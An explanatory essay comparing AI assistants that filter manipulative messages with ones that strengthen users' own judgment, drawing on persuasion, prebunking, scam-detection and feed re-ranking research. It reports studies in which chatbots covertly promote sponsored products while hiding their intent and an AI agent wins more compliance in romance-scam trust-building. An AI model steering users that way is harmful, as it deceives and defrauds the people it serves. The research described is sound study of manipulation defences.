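# Boosting versus filtering: AI assistants that strengthen judgment or substitute for it

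## Two kinds of protective assistant

A protective assistant is an AI system that works for a user to reduce the effect of manipulation by others. There are two broad kinds, filters and boosts. A filter blocks, ranks down, summarizes or rewrites a message before the user sees it, much as a spam filter does with email. A boost improves the user's own ability to decide, for example by teaching her a routine for finding out who is behind an offer. Engineers can build both into one product. After a year with a good filter, a user has seen less manipulation, whereas a year with a good boost should make her better at recognizing it.

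Interest in these assistants has grown with conversational AI. Unlike a scam letter that is the same for everyone, a chatbot can drop an argument that fails, try another, and use something the person mentioned ten minutes earlier. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) write in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that defenses built for static posts may not carry over to chatbots, partly because chatbots can adapt over many turns. Chatbots often have personal information to draw on. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude let people enter their occupation, interests or values, and also store memories about them. It is unclear how much more persuasive tailoring makes a chatbot. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite some experiments that found a gain of about three percentage points and others that found little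 or no gain. They also report that people who interact with AI for longer, and in more personal ways, are more likely to find its output persuasive.

People also tend not to notice when an assistant steers them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When a search page ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of people picked one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% picked one, and fewer than one in four of these shoppers reported any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, only 14.6% noticed bias, though the share who picked a sponsored title also fell, to 40.7%. People might look harder for bias with savings at stake than when choosing a free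 e-book.

The stakes are highest in fraud. In romance-baiting scams, an operator spends weeks building an emotional bond and then leads the victim to a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared human operators with an AI agent in the trust-building stage. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. But Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better there than human manipulation.

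### Persuasion, manipulation, nudges and boosts

Persuasion is any influence, by a human or an AI system, aimed at changing what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its aims, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if those reasons survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny by hiding its aim, exploiting a weakness in judgment or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which deliberately causes a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes options away by force.

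This distinction is hard to apply. Researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and the same sentence can be either. "The offer closes at six" is useful information if the deadline is real and a pressure tactic if the seller invented it. Whoever builds a filter has to settle thousands of such cases a day by rule, usually without knowing whether the claim is true.

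Nudge and boost are two more terms from behavioral public policy. A nudge steers a choice by changing how the options are presented, without forbidding any of them or significantly changing economic incentives. The stock example is placing fruit at eye level in a canteen. A boost, as Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define it, targets competences rather than immediate behavior, and its aim must be visible to the person, who can decline it. They suggest telling the two apart by removing the intervention, since behavior goes back to what it was after a nudge but the effect of a successful long-term boost should persist. They also allow for short-term boosts, which improve a decision only in the setting where someone supplies them. Warnings are harder to classify. Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, class warnings, reminders and disclosures as "educative nudges", so a pop-up reading "this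 may be a scam" informs the user but may not teach her anything that lasts.

### One scale of designs

Ordering the designs by how much judgment they leave to the user is more useful than sorting every product into two categories, which hides many of the differences between them.

| Design | What the assistant does | What the user still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Withholds the message, or stops the action it asks for | Nothing, unless she goes looking |
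| Rewrite | Removes flattery, pressure or falsehood and passes on the rest | The cleaned-up offer |
| Rank down | Leaves the message available but puts it lower or in a side folder | Whether to open it |
| Flag | Shows the message with a mark | What the mark means and whether to heed it |
| Explain | Names the tactic and what the sender stands to gain | Whether the explanation is right, and what to do |
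| Ask questions | Prompts her reasoning and gives no verdict first | The whole case, with help |
| Train beforehand | Teaches tactics or checks in advance | The whole case, alone |

The first three designs are filters and the last is a full boost. Research on misinformation has a similar division. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of work on false health information, separates system-level limits on what people can post from individual-level measures. Following earlier work, it classes media literacy and prebunking (teaching people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it, often with a weakened example) as "boosting". Most of the argument is about the middle of the scale.

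A flag, for instance, helps only if people learn something new from it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on conversations about public policy, 98% of participants who saw no label already knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so an "AI" label could give them little new information. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did reduce persuasion, although about one in five people who received that disclosure failed to recall it correctly afterwards. In the book-buying experiment, by contrast, 55.5% of shoppers still chose promoted titles after an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label, and the drop was not statistically significant. The explaining design goes further than either of these disclosures. For example, the DISARM interface of Smith and colleagues highlights the wording and identifies both the tactic and the hidden incentive.

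The scale measures how much judgment is left to the user at the moment of contact, but the order can change over time. A block that lasts ten minutes may produce more thinking than a flag that people click away. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites security research in which interface elements that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

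### The retired teacher

Suppose a retired teacher has taken part of her pension as a lump sum, and an advertisement leads her to an investment chatbot. Over two weeks, it remembers her grandchildren's names and tells her that she grasps markets faster than most professionals. Then one afternoon it tells her that a place in a private fund is open until six and that she should transfer $20,000 now. The flattery and the deadline are meant to keep her from checking the offer.

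A filter sits between her and the chatbot. It might delete the Thursday message, pass it on without the praise and the deadline, or hold the payment at her bank. If the filter doesn't tell her what it did, she may never learn that anyone tried to influence her.

A just-in-time warning appears as soon as the assistant detects manipulation. She can still read the whole message and send the money, but beside the message she also sees a notice that sudden deadlines are a common pressure tactic and that the chatbot's operator may profit from her transfer.

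A Socratic assistant guides her reasoning with questions before it offers any verdict. It might ask what she would lose by waiting until Monday, and how she could confirm that the fund exists without using a link from the chatbot. Whether this protects her depends on her answers.

Prior training took place in March, when she practiced on weakened examples of false deadlines and learned to look up any firm in the official register before sending it money. On Thursday no assistant appears on her screen, so she has to remember to do this herself while someone she has come to like tells her to hurry.

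### What counts as success

Researchers can judge a single transfer by whether the money stays in her account, but to compare designs they need to count errors over many messages. They borrow signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies it to news, with true information as the signal, so a "hit" means accepting something true. For a manipulation detector, the signal is manipulation. A hit is a manipulative message it catches, and a miss is one it lets through. A false alarm is an honest message treated as manipulative, such as her real accountant's reminder about a tax deadline. A correct rejection is an honest message left alone. The same four counts can describe software, the teacher, or the two working together.

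Hits alone say very little. Take 100 manipulative and 100 honest messages, and suppose that before a course the teacher flags 60 of the manipulative ones and 20 of the honest ones. After the course she flags 80 and 40. She now catches a third more manipulation, which would look splendid in a brochure. Yet she has not become any better at telling the two apart. The standard index of discrimination is

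d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Before the course d′ is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. After it d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, which is the same. Only her threshold for suspicion has moved.

This is the difference between discernment, the ability to tell honest from manipulative, and general distrust. The difference matters because a person who distrusts everything also ignores her bank's genuine fraud alert. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* examined this concern after other studies had found that prebunking (also called inoculation) can make people more likely to call any statement false. Prebunking focused on accuracy made participants slightly better at judging false statements that favored delaying climate action, and had practically no effect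 on their judgments of true statements. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments that also found better discernment without general distrust. However, much of the research can't be used to tell the two apart. Of the 42 studies pooled in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, 31 reported how credible people found misinformation and only 12 reported credibility discernment. Thirty-five took their measurements immediately, when the lesson was freshest.

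People are already fairly good at telling true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis with 194,438 participants, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than fact-checked false news (a standardized difference of 1.12), with a smaller lean toward skepticism (0.32). But a researcher had asked those participants to judge, and nobody asks the teacher on Thursday. An assistant that merely prompts her to use the judgment she already has might therefore help more than expected, though a message tailored to her is harder to judge than a stock headline.

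An aided test scores people while they are using the assistant, an unaided test scores them on new cases afterward without it, and the two can give very different results. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake, discussed their answers with a chatbot that argued for the correct one, and then judged new pairs alone. Accuracy rose by 21% during the assisted sessions, but in the unaided tests after the conversations it was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. These results don't establish that the chatbot destroyed people's skill, because the sample was small, each test after a conversation had only a handful of new items, and unaided scores taken before the conversations showed no significant change. Still, participants showed no sign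 of learning over the month, and an experiment that measured only aided accuracy would have reported a success.

So a design can do well on one measure and badly on another without anyone having made a mistake. A silent filter can have a very high hit rate, but the teacher learns nothing from it because she never sees what it caught. Training may leave her with more misses than the filter would, but she can still use it when she is on the telephone. People can also become better at resisting manipulation without noticing it more often. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that one kind of warning made people less likely to follow steered advice, even though they flagged manipulation no more often. The filter's hit rate can also be misleading. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether beliefs or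 behavior changed, so a filter could remove most of the cues and still leave the effective ones.

People take three positions on these trade-offs. Some favor filtering, some favor boosting, and some would combine them, using filters for some threats and supporting judgment everywhere else. They disagree on six questions: which design respects a person's control over her beliefs, whether training works, whether relying on an assistant erodes skill, what happens when the defender fails, whether human judgment can keep pace with AI persuaders, and who is left unprotected.

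## The case for filtering

People who favor filtering start by pointing out that a persuader with a language model can produce another message for almost nothing, but somebody still has to spend time reading it. The retired teacher would need about 28 hours to spend ten seconds on each of 10,000 messages, and another 10,000 could arrive before she finished. Software can check them all without getting tired.

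A filter also requires no effort or talent from the user. The teacher may have all the skill she needs but be unable to use it on Thursday afternoon, when flattery and a deadline impair her judgment. She can choose a filter weeks earlier, when nobody is rushing her, and flattery has no effect on it, though attackers have other ways to fool software.

### Guardian Angels

In *Guardian Angels* (2025, last revised June 2026), the essayist Gwern describes phoning a great-aunt to ask whether he could borrow her driveway. Her voicemail was full every time. Her daughter eventually explained that the great-aunt kept it full on purpose. There were too many phone scams, and she no longer trusted herself to handle her calls, so she screened everything through her daughter. Gwern expects AI attackers to keep improving, and asks why he should be any better off in a few years.

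Gwern proposes a "guardian angel", a language model trained on one person's emails, chats and other writing until it can predict what that person would say and choose. Most of his essay is about productivity and training methods. In its one sentence on screening, he says people could use such agents to check all their messages for advanced attacks, such as networks of fake media or phishing aimed at a particular person. He gives no scoring rule, threshold or rewriting method for this, and reports no test of it.

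Other parts of the design would still be useful in a filter. A model that has detailed knowledge of the teacher could detect that a $20,000 transfer is out of character for her. It would keep learning from her corrections, so it shouldn't repeat a mistake. It would also consult her when unsure, eventually with only a few hard questions a day. Gwern also speculates that a model with a settled sense of whom it works for would be harder to hijack with instructions hidden in a message. One of his principles is that the model must not steer its user in any way that doesn't come from the user herself.

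Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month, at least at first, and rates his confidence in the proposal as "possible". In summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype trained on his own writing, and the tests he describes involve drafting essays and answering readers' questions. The essay explains well why someone might want a filter, but it isn't evidence that his would work.

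### How a filter works

A filter first has to intercept the message, which it can do in the telephone network, on the phone, in the browser or at the bank. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains how to do this with a browser extension. The extension captures the posts that a social media site sends to the user's computer and changes them before the page displays them. The company that runs the site doesn't have to cooperate, but this kind of extension works only on the website and not in the phone app, where people do most of their scrolling.

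The filter then scores the message. Simple filters look for suspicious words or phrases, and more capable ones use a language model to judge how closely the text fits a description of manipulation. *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) presents a browser extension that looks for wording likely to trigger a cognitive bias. Its phrase matching took less than a millisecond, whereas its language models typically took between three and four seconds, and a small model running inside the browser sometimes took more than fifteen. Designers can therefore use a fast check to decide which messages need a slower one. In the feed experiment that Piccardi and colleagues use as their example, a small classifier picked out the political posts, and only those went to a GPT model for scoring.

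Next, the filter compares the score with a threshold and acts on anything above it. It can block the message, as an ad blocker does. It can move it down the feed by a fixed distance, such as 100 places, or further for worse scores. It can replace the message with a summary ("A firm you have not dealt with before is asking for $20,000"), or rewrite it to keep the offer and remove the pressure. When the filter blocks a post or moves it down, another post takes its place. Piccardi and colleagues advise experimenters to record the replacement, since it could explain part of any effect.

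### Where to set the threshold

Suppose 100 of the teacher's 10,000 messages are manipulative, and her filter catches 95% of those but wrongly removes 0.5% of the honest ones. It stops 95 manipulative messages, misses 5, and removes about 50 of the 9,900 honest messages. About a third of the messages it removes are therefore honest.

This is a very good filter. Its d′ is about 4.2, compared with 1.1 for the teacher. If she judged the same 10,000 messages herself, as well as she did before her course, she would catch 60 manipulative messages and throw out 1,980 honest ones. The filter's errors look bad only because honest messages outnumber manipulative ones by 99 to 1. In general, the share of removed messages that are honest is

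(1 − π)F / [(1 − π)F + πH]

where π is the proportion of messages that are manipulative, and H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates as before. If only one message in 1,000 were manipulative, the same filter would be wrong in 84% of its removals. If one in ten were, it would be wrong in fewer than 5%.

Raising the threshold saves honest messages and lets more manipulation through. The right place for it depends on what each error costs. If a false alarm costs A, a miss costs M, and p is the probability that a message is manipulative, removing it is worthwhile when

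p > A / (A + M)

If missing a manipulative message would cost the teacher $20,000, and losing her accountant's reminder would cost her a $200 penalty, she should want the filter to act on anything with more than about a 1% chance of being manipulative. If the worst a message could do is talk her into a $10 subscription, that threshold rises to 95%. So a single threshold for all her messages makes little sense. The threshold should also depend on the action. A mistaken warning that wastes five seconds does much less harm than a mistakenly deleted letter, so a filter can warn far more readily than it deletes.

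Kang and colleagues accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms because they judged that false alarms do more damage to users' trust. They tested their detector on news articles in which annotators had marked propaganda techniques, because they knew of no dataset labeled for cognitive bias triggers. The annotators' labels matched 62.6% of the techniques the detector reported. Its overall score implies that it found a little under half of the techniques the annotators had marked. The test used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better, but these figures are far from 95% and 0.5%.

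### Scam detection on phones

The largest deployed filters deal with fraud, where most people agree on what to stop. Google's *How Android protects you from scams* (2025) claims that Android's defenses protect users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages every month. It also says that in one month Google barred over 100 million suspicious numbers from RCS, the successor to ordinary text messaging. Barring a number can stop a scam before anyone sends it.

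Google's Scam Detection flags suspicious phone calls and lets the user decide whether to hang up. It listens for speech patterns common in fraud and, according to 9to5Google's *Scam Detection comes to Samsung's S26 Phone app*, alerts the user with a sound and a vibration so that she looks at the screen. This flag depends on the same scoring and threshold as a block. On Pixel 9 and later phones, the scoring runs on Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to work on the device, and Google says that it neither stores the audio nor sends it anywhere. The feature is off by default. On its help page *Use Scam Detection*, Google warns that the feature "is not 100% accurate" and that scammers constantly change their tactics.

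Scam Detection also ignores calls from the user's contacts. This presumably spares her many false alarms, but it means the feature can miss a scammer who fakes a relative's number and voice. Google has a separate check for that, which is on by default. When a contact calls and both people use Google's phone app, the two devices exchange a silent signal to confirm that the call comes from the contact's phone. No one has to judge what the caller says, so the check works even if a scammer imitates her daughter's voice perfectly. It doesn't stop scams by strangers who call from their real numbers.

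Google's figure of 10 billion counts what its systems suspected were scams. It doesn't measure how many scams got through, or how many of the suspected ones were legitimate. *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* reports that Gemini Nano outperformed Google's other models in a beta test of call detection, but this compares only Google's own products. In a YouGov survey commissioned by Google, Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report having received no scam texts in the previous week.

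That result is easy to misread, and ChannelNews' *Android Users 58% Less Likely to Get Scam Texts Than iPhone Owners* misreads it in its headline. If, for example, 20% of iPhone users and 31.6% of Android users reported no scam texts, Android users would be 58% more likely to report none but only 14.5% less likely to report getting one. The article passes on a sensible caution that people's reports may reflect perception as much as performance. It adds that the security firm Leviathan rated Google's Pixel 10 Pro ahead of the iPhone 17 for scam protection, citing its call screening, scam detection and real-time alerts, but having these features doesn't show how many scams they catch.

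### Re-ranking social media feeds

Researchers outside the companies have measured more in social media feeds, although they studied political hostility rather than manipulation. An early experiment, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), gave participants a feed in which GPT-4 had ranked posts hostile to democratic norms lower. Their animosity toward the other party averaged 69.3, compared with 74.8 for people who saw a feed ranked by engagement. Ranking the posts by hand gave almost the same result, and people spent about as long on each feed.

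Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues then tried this on real X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model gave each political post one point for each of eight themes it expressed, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that scored four or more went to the bottom of the feed, where people could still scroll to them. The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline.

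In the experiment that reduced exposure, participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. Afterward they rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. They also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though this difference didn't appear in the survey after the experiment. In a parallel experiment that moved more hostile posts up the feed, participants rated the other party about 2.5 degrees colder. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the opposite results make it more believable that the posts caused the changes in warmth.

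The most useful finding for the case for filtering may be that 74.2% of participants across the study noticed no effect on their experience of X. Participants only had to install an extension, and it changed how some of them felt. Critics can use the same finding, since someone could also re-rank a feed for worse ends without most users noticing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team "didn't remove anything" because of concerns about censorship.

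*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. For six months around the same election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers with either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Across the five alternatives, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. These effects are small, though the researchers point out that the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year. They found no significant change in news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

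Not all five alternatives were filters. One moved constructive posts up and hostile posts down, and it reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations without a significant drop in reported experience. A version that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect. This may mean that demoting hostile posts mattered, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. Both versions used classifiers from Google Jigsaw, which helped fund them. The largest reduction, 0.044, came from adding news from reputable sources. So the average result is partly evidence for giving people better material, which a filter doesn't do.

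A filter for manipulation would also need a different scorer. A furious post about the other party may be sincere, and the chatbot that tried to get the teacher's $20,000 was charming. The screening method carries over, since these experiments show that a language model can screen live feeds for months without driving people off the platforms. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by about as much. The code is public, according to the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025), so other developers can build ranking systems that don't depend on a platform's own algorithm.

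### Rewriting and the hidden original

Rewriting looks attractive because the user keeps the message and loses only the manipulation. Suppose the chatbot writes to the teacher: "Someone as sharp as you will see this at once. Our chief economist has approved your place, but it closes at six. Transfer $20,000 now." A rewriting filter might remove the flattery, the borrowed authority and the urgency, and pass on "A private fund invites you to invest $20,000."

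The filter removed the deadline and the praise, which were the best signs that the message was a scam. The cleaned-up version reads like a routine offer from a respectable firm. It would have been better to block the message, or to leave it unchanged and point out the deadline.

Filtering can also distort honest messages, and a filter that treats urgency as manipulation will work worst when something really is urgent. If the teacher's daughter writes "Mom, DON'T send it, the regulator says they're crooks!", her message contains urgency, loaded language and an appeal to authority. A calmer version might say that her daughter has some concerns about the investment, which could be true but would leave out how worried her daughter is and why.

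Some evidence suggests that models can change the tone of a message. *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) reports that rewriting hateful and toxic comments in another style often shifted their emotional tone from negative toward neutral or positive, while preserving their meaning. But a language model assessed the emotional tone, so the result doesn't establish how a person would feel on receiving the rewrite. Kang and colleagues describe the rewrites in their extension as equivalent in meaning to the originals, but acknowledge that they know of no benchmark for the quality of such rewrites and leave user studies to future work.

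The main objection to rewriting is that the user never sees the original, so she can't judge it or correct the filter's mistakes. When a letter goes missing, she may eventually wonder where it is, but a fluent rewrite gives her no reason to suspect that the sender wrote anything else.

Defenders of rewriting reply that the filter can keep the original and show it on request. The Vigil extension marks the text it has changed, and the user can click "Restore Original" to see the sender's words. In its normal mode, she also sees the original first and asks for the rewrite herself. Its automatic mode covers each new item while the model works and then rewrites or hides it, so she doesn't see the original unless she goes back for it. Kang and colleagues say that they designed the system to augment the user's judgment, not replace it, but in automatic mode, whether it does so depends on how often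 she checks the originals.

She only needs to check the messages the filter acted on. In the worked example there were about 145 of these out of 10,000, so at ten seconds each she could look through the originals in 24 minutes, compared with 28 hours for all 10,000. To find the 50 honest ones she would have to read the 95 manipulative ones too, but she could do it on Sunday with her daughter beside her. By then the chatbot's six o'clock deadline would have passed, though her accountant's deadline might have passed too.

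## The case for boosting

When the teacher reviews her filter's decisions, she still has to tell her accountant's reminder from a scam, and using the filter hasn't taught her how. People who favor boosting want her to have that skill. They also point out that a filter works only where someone has installed it, while manipulators can reach her by phone, at the front door, or in an app that a browser extension can't filter.

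### What a boost changes

The main theory of boosting comes from Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff. They use retirement savings to show how boosts differ from nudges. Save More Tomorrow, a well-known nudge, gets employees to commit now to saving part of their future pay rises. It works because people give up future money more easily than present money, and because they rarely get around to leaving once enrolled. The scheme uses both weaknesses without correcting them. A boost with the same goal would teach employees a few simple rules for saving and help them imagine their future selves living on the money. This boost is hypothetical, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff don't claim that it would raise savings more than the nudge does.

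Advocates of boosting have evidence that simple rules can work. In one experiment, owners of very small businesses learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to write an IOU whenever they moved cash between them. Their financial practices improved more than those of owners who took a standard accounting course. A boost usually teaches a procedure like this, so showing someone how to look up a source is more of a boost than telling her not to trust everything online.

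Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's best example of a boost that passes their reversibility test (its effect outlasts the intervention) comes from medical statistics. Suppose a man tests positive for prostate cancer. About 6.3% of men like him have the disease, the test detects 21% of cases, and it wrongly gives a positive result to 6% of healthy men. Many doctors can't work out what his result means. It is much easier with whole people. Of 1,000 such men, 63 have cancer and 13 of those test positive, while 56 of the 937 healthy men also test positive. So 13 of the 69 positive results are correct, or about 19%. Psychologists taught people to do this conversion themselves in under two hours, and 15 weeks later their performance had not dropped. (The teacher could use the same method to work out how many of her filter's removals are mistakes.)

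The reversibility test has an exception. A nudge that people encounter every day, such as rearranged food in a canteen, may create a habit that lasts after someone moves the food back. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say the nudge has then become a boost. By the same reasoning, a course that everyone forgets within a month has failed as a long-term boost.

All this assumes that people can learn to judge better. Supporters of nudging often doubt it, because people, even experts, have made systematic reasoning errors in decades of experiments. Herzog and Hertwig reply that those experiments mostly used written scenarios and gave people no practice or feedback. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers more often let people repeat a task and see how they had done, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians.

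This is a reasonable answer, but it is hard to learn to recognize manipulation from experience. The teacher may discover that the fund was fake only weeks after paying, and if she turns down an honest offer, she may never find out that it was honest. Someone would have to provide the practice and feedback.

### When to boost and when to nudge

Hertwig (2017), in *When to consider boosting*, gives policymakers six rules for choosing between the two:

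1. If people lack the ability or motivation to learn a new skill, a nudge is likely to be more efficient.
2. If policymakers don't know what people want, or if people's goals differ or conflict, a boost will lead to fewer errors.
3. If a nudge works only when people don't notice it, they can't easily reverse its effect, and it is paternalistic.
4. If governments don't always act in people's interest, or let companies create "toxic" choice environments, boosts protect people better.
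5. If the aim is lasting behavior that carries over to new settings, a boost is better, other things being equal.
6. If either approach risks serious unforeseen side effects, consider the other.

Hertwig treats the first four as requirements, so no other advantage can make up for failing one. He weighs the last two in a cost-benefit comparison, where nudges often do well. Rearranging every school cafeteria is probably cheaper and more effective than teaching a whole country to interpret nutrition labels. He therefore thinks the case for boosting is weakest when people have little ability or motivation to learn, or when an effective boost would be expensive. Even then, he worries that someone who can't learn a new skill may also be unable to opt out of a default that doesn't suit her.

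These rules don't apply perfectly to protective assistants. A filter that ranks a message lower is much like a nudge, but one that deletes the message removes an option, which a nudge never does. Still, the second rule helps explain why filters make mistakes. One retired teacher may want to hear about risky investments and another may not, so a filter with a single threshold will be wrong for one of them. The third rule counts against any filter that works only if the person it protects doesn't know about it.

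The first and fourth rules conflict in her case. The company behind the investment chatbot is hardly a benevolent designer, so she needs skills of her own. But people who favor filtering point out that she may be unable to use them on Thursday afternoon. Hertwig doesn't specify which consideration should take priority. Herzog and Hertwig accept that both approaches might work in some settings and that neither will in others.

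Hertwig also mentions a game-theoretic analysis in which policymakers decline to boost people, even when a boost would be best for everyone at the time, because a bias that people have lost can't be used to steer them later. He is unsure whether real policymakers think this way. A company that charges a monthly fee for a filter might have a similar reason not to teach its customers to manage without one.

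### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers have a quick way of judging an unfamiliar website. Instead of studying the page to see whether its claims make sense, which researchers call vertical reading, they leave it and find out what other people say about its source. This is lateral reading. The teacher could do it in four steps:

1. Before reading the fund's page closely, note the name of the firm and open a new tab.
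2. Search for the firm by name, without using any link that the chatbot supplied.
3. Read what several independent sources say about it, and look it up in the official register of financial firms.
4. Return to the offer only if the firm is what it claims to be.

The method works because a scammer controls everything on his own page but much less of what appears elsewhere. He can write a convincing history of the fund and invent a chief economist, so by studying the page more closely, the teacher only reads more of his material.

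*Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) reports that training in lateral reading has helped people assess the credibility of websites, including in a field study in high school government classes across a school district. Instructors can demonstrate the method and then guide students as they practice, and pop-up graphics can remind social media users to do it. But students in a lesson know they are supposed to check something, while the teacher using the chatbot sees no unfamiliar web page that might make her suspicious. To read laterally, she would have to stop chatting and look up both the fund and the company that runs the chatbot.

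### Prebunking

Prebunking prepares people for a manipulation technique, whereas lateral reading checks the source. It is also called inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. The teacher first hears that people may try to rush her into a decision. She then sees a weak example, such as "Only two toasters left, and the sale ends in nine minutes!" Much less is at stake than her pension, so she can look at the trick calmly. She learns that a deadline leaves no time for checking, and she gets questions to ask, such as who set the deadline and whether an honest seller would refuse her an extra day. Finally, she practices on new messages. Some of these should have genuine deadlines, or she may learn to distrust every deadline, including real ones such as the tax deadline.

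Researchers have tested prebunking many times, mostly on news and social media posts. The meta-analysis of 33 experiments mentioned earlier, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), covered 37,075 participants judging reliable and unreliable news. Prebunking raised d′ and left the threshold for suspicion about the same. This is the best evidence that prebunking improves discernment, at least when researchers give people items to judge.

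Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) report less encouraging results in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Their five studies, with 7,286 participants, used headlines based on real true and false news and varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative. Prebunking about emotional manipulation helped people recognize it but did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. They improved at that only when the researchers also drew their attention to accuracy, and then mainly because they believed more of the true headlines.

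The two findings are compatible. Many earlier experiments used invented posts in which the manipulative items were also the unreliable ones, so spotting the manipulation was enough to get the right answer. Outside the laboratory, manipulation and unreliability don't always occur together. The frantic message from the teacher's daughter is emotional and true, while a polite letter from a fake accountant may contain no pressure. Prebunking can help the teacher notice that someone is pushing her, which is worth knowing even if the claim is true, but she still needs a way to check the facts.

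People also have to remember the lesson. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants that followed people for longer than most studies do. Text or video lessons could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Booster sessions that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped maintain the effect.

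So a lesson in March may well help the teacher in April, but she shouldn't rely on it in November without a refresher. That is a weaker result than the one for the statistics training, where performance didn't decline over 15 weeks, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. Prebunking also takes more work than it appears to, since someone has to provide the refreshers and she has to keep wanting them.

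### Personal rules

With a fixed rule, the teacher doesn't have to recognize manipulation at all. She decides in advance what she will do whenever a certain kind of request arrives:

- If anyone contacts me about my bank account, I will end the call or chat and ring the number printed on my bank card.
- If a payment is over $500 and goes to someone I haven't paid before, I will wait until the next day and tell my daughter about it first.

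Psychologists call such if-then plans implementation intentions. They connect an action to a cue, so the person has less to work out when the cue appears. Hertwig cites them as a boost that requires very little thought, which makes them useful for people who cannot or will not train much.

Suppose 20 requests a year fall under her rules and one is fraudulent. If each check takes five minutes, she spends 100 minutes a year on checking, most of it on legitimate requests. But she no longer has to rely on her moderate skill at spotting scams, because she checks all 20. As long as she follows the rules, they would protect her from even a perfect imitation of her bank.

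There is some evidence that delays help people control themselves. Hertwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that 12 financial self-control strategies, including waiting before a purchase, reduced spending and increased saving. They also describe one sec, a phone app that makes users wait before opening apps they have chosen to use less. After six weeks, people were opening those apps 57% less often. But overspending and scrolling don't involve an opponent, whereas a scammer will try to talk the teacher out of her rule. He may tell her that criminals have taken over the bank's phone line and that she must call a different number, which is why the number she calls has to come from her card.

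A one-day wait is also a weak defense against two weeks of flattery. If she spends the day looking forward to her profits, she may be just as convinced in the morning, so the rule should include a task for that day, such as telling her daughter about the offer. The rule can also make her miss real bargains, since some do close at six.

She could ask her bank to enforce the delay by holding every payment to a new recipient overnight. Hertwig calls this kind of arrangement self-nudging, and considers it a boost to the extent that the person understands how it works and sets it up for herself. This hold would be technically identical to the one the previous section described as a filter, but she chose it, knows why it is there and can remove it. A later section considers whether that also makes it morally better.

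### How an assistant could deliver boosts

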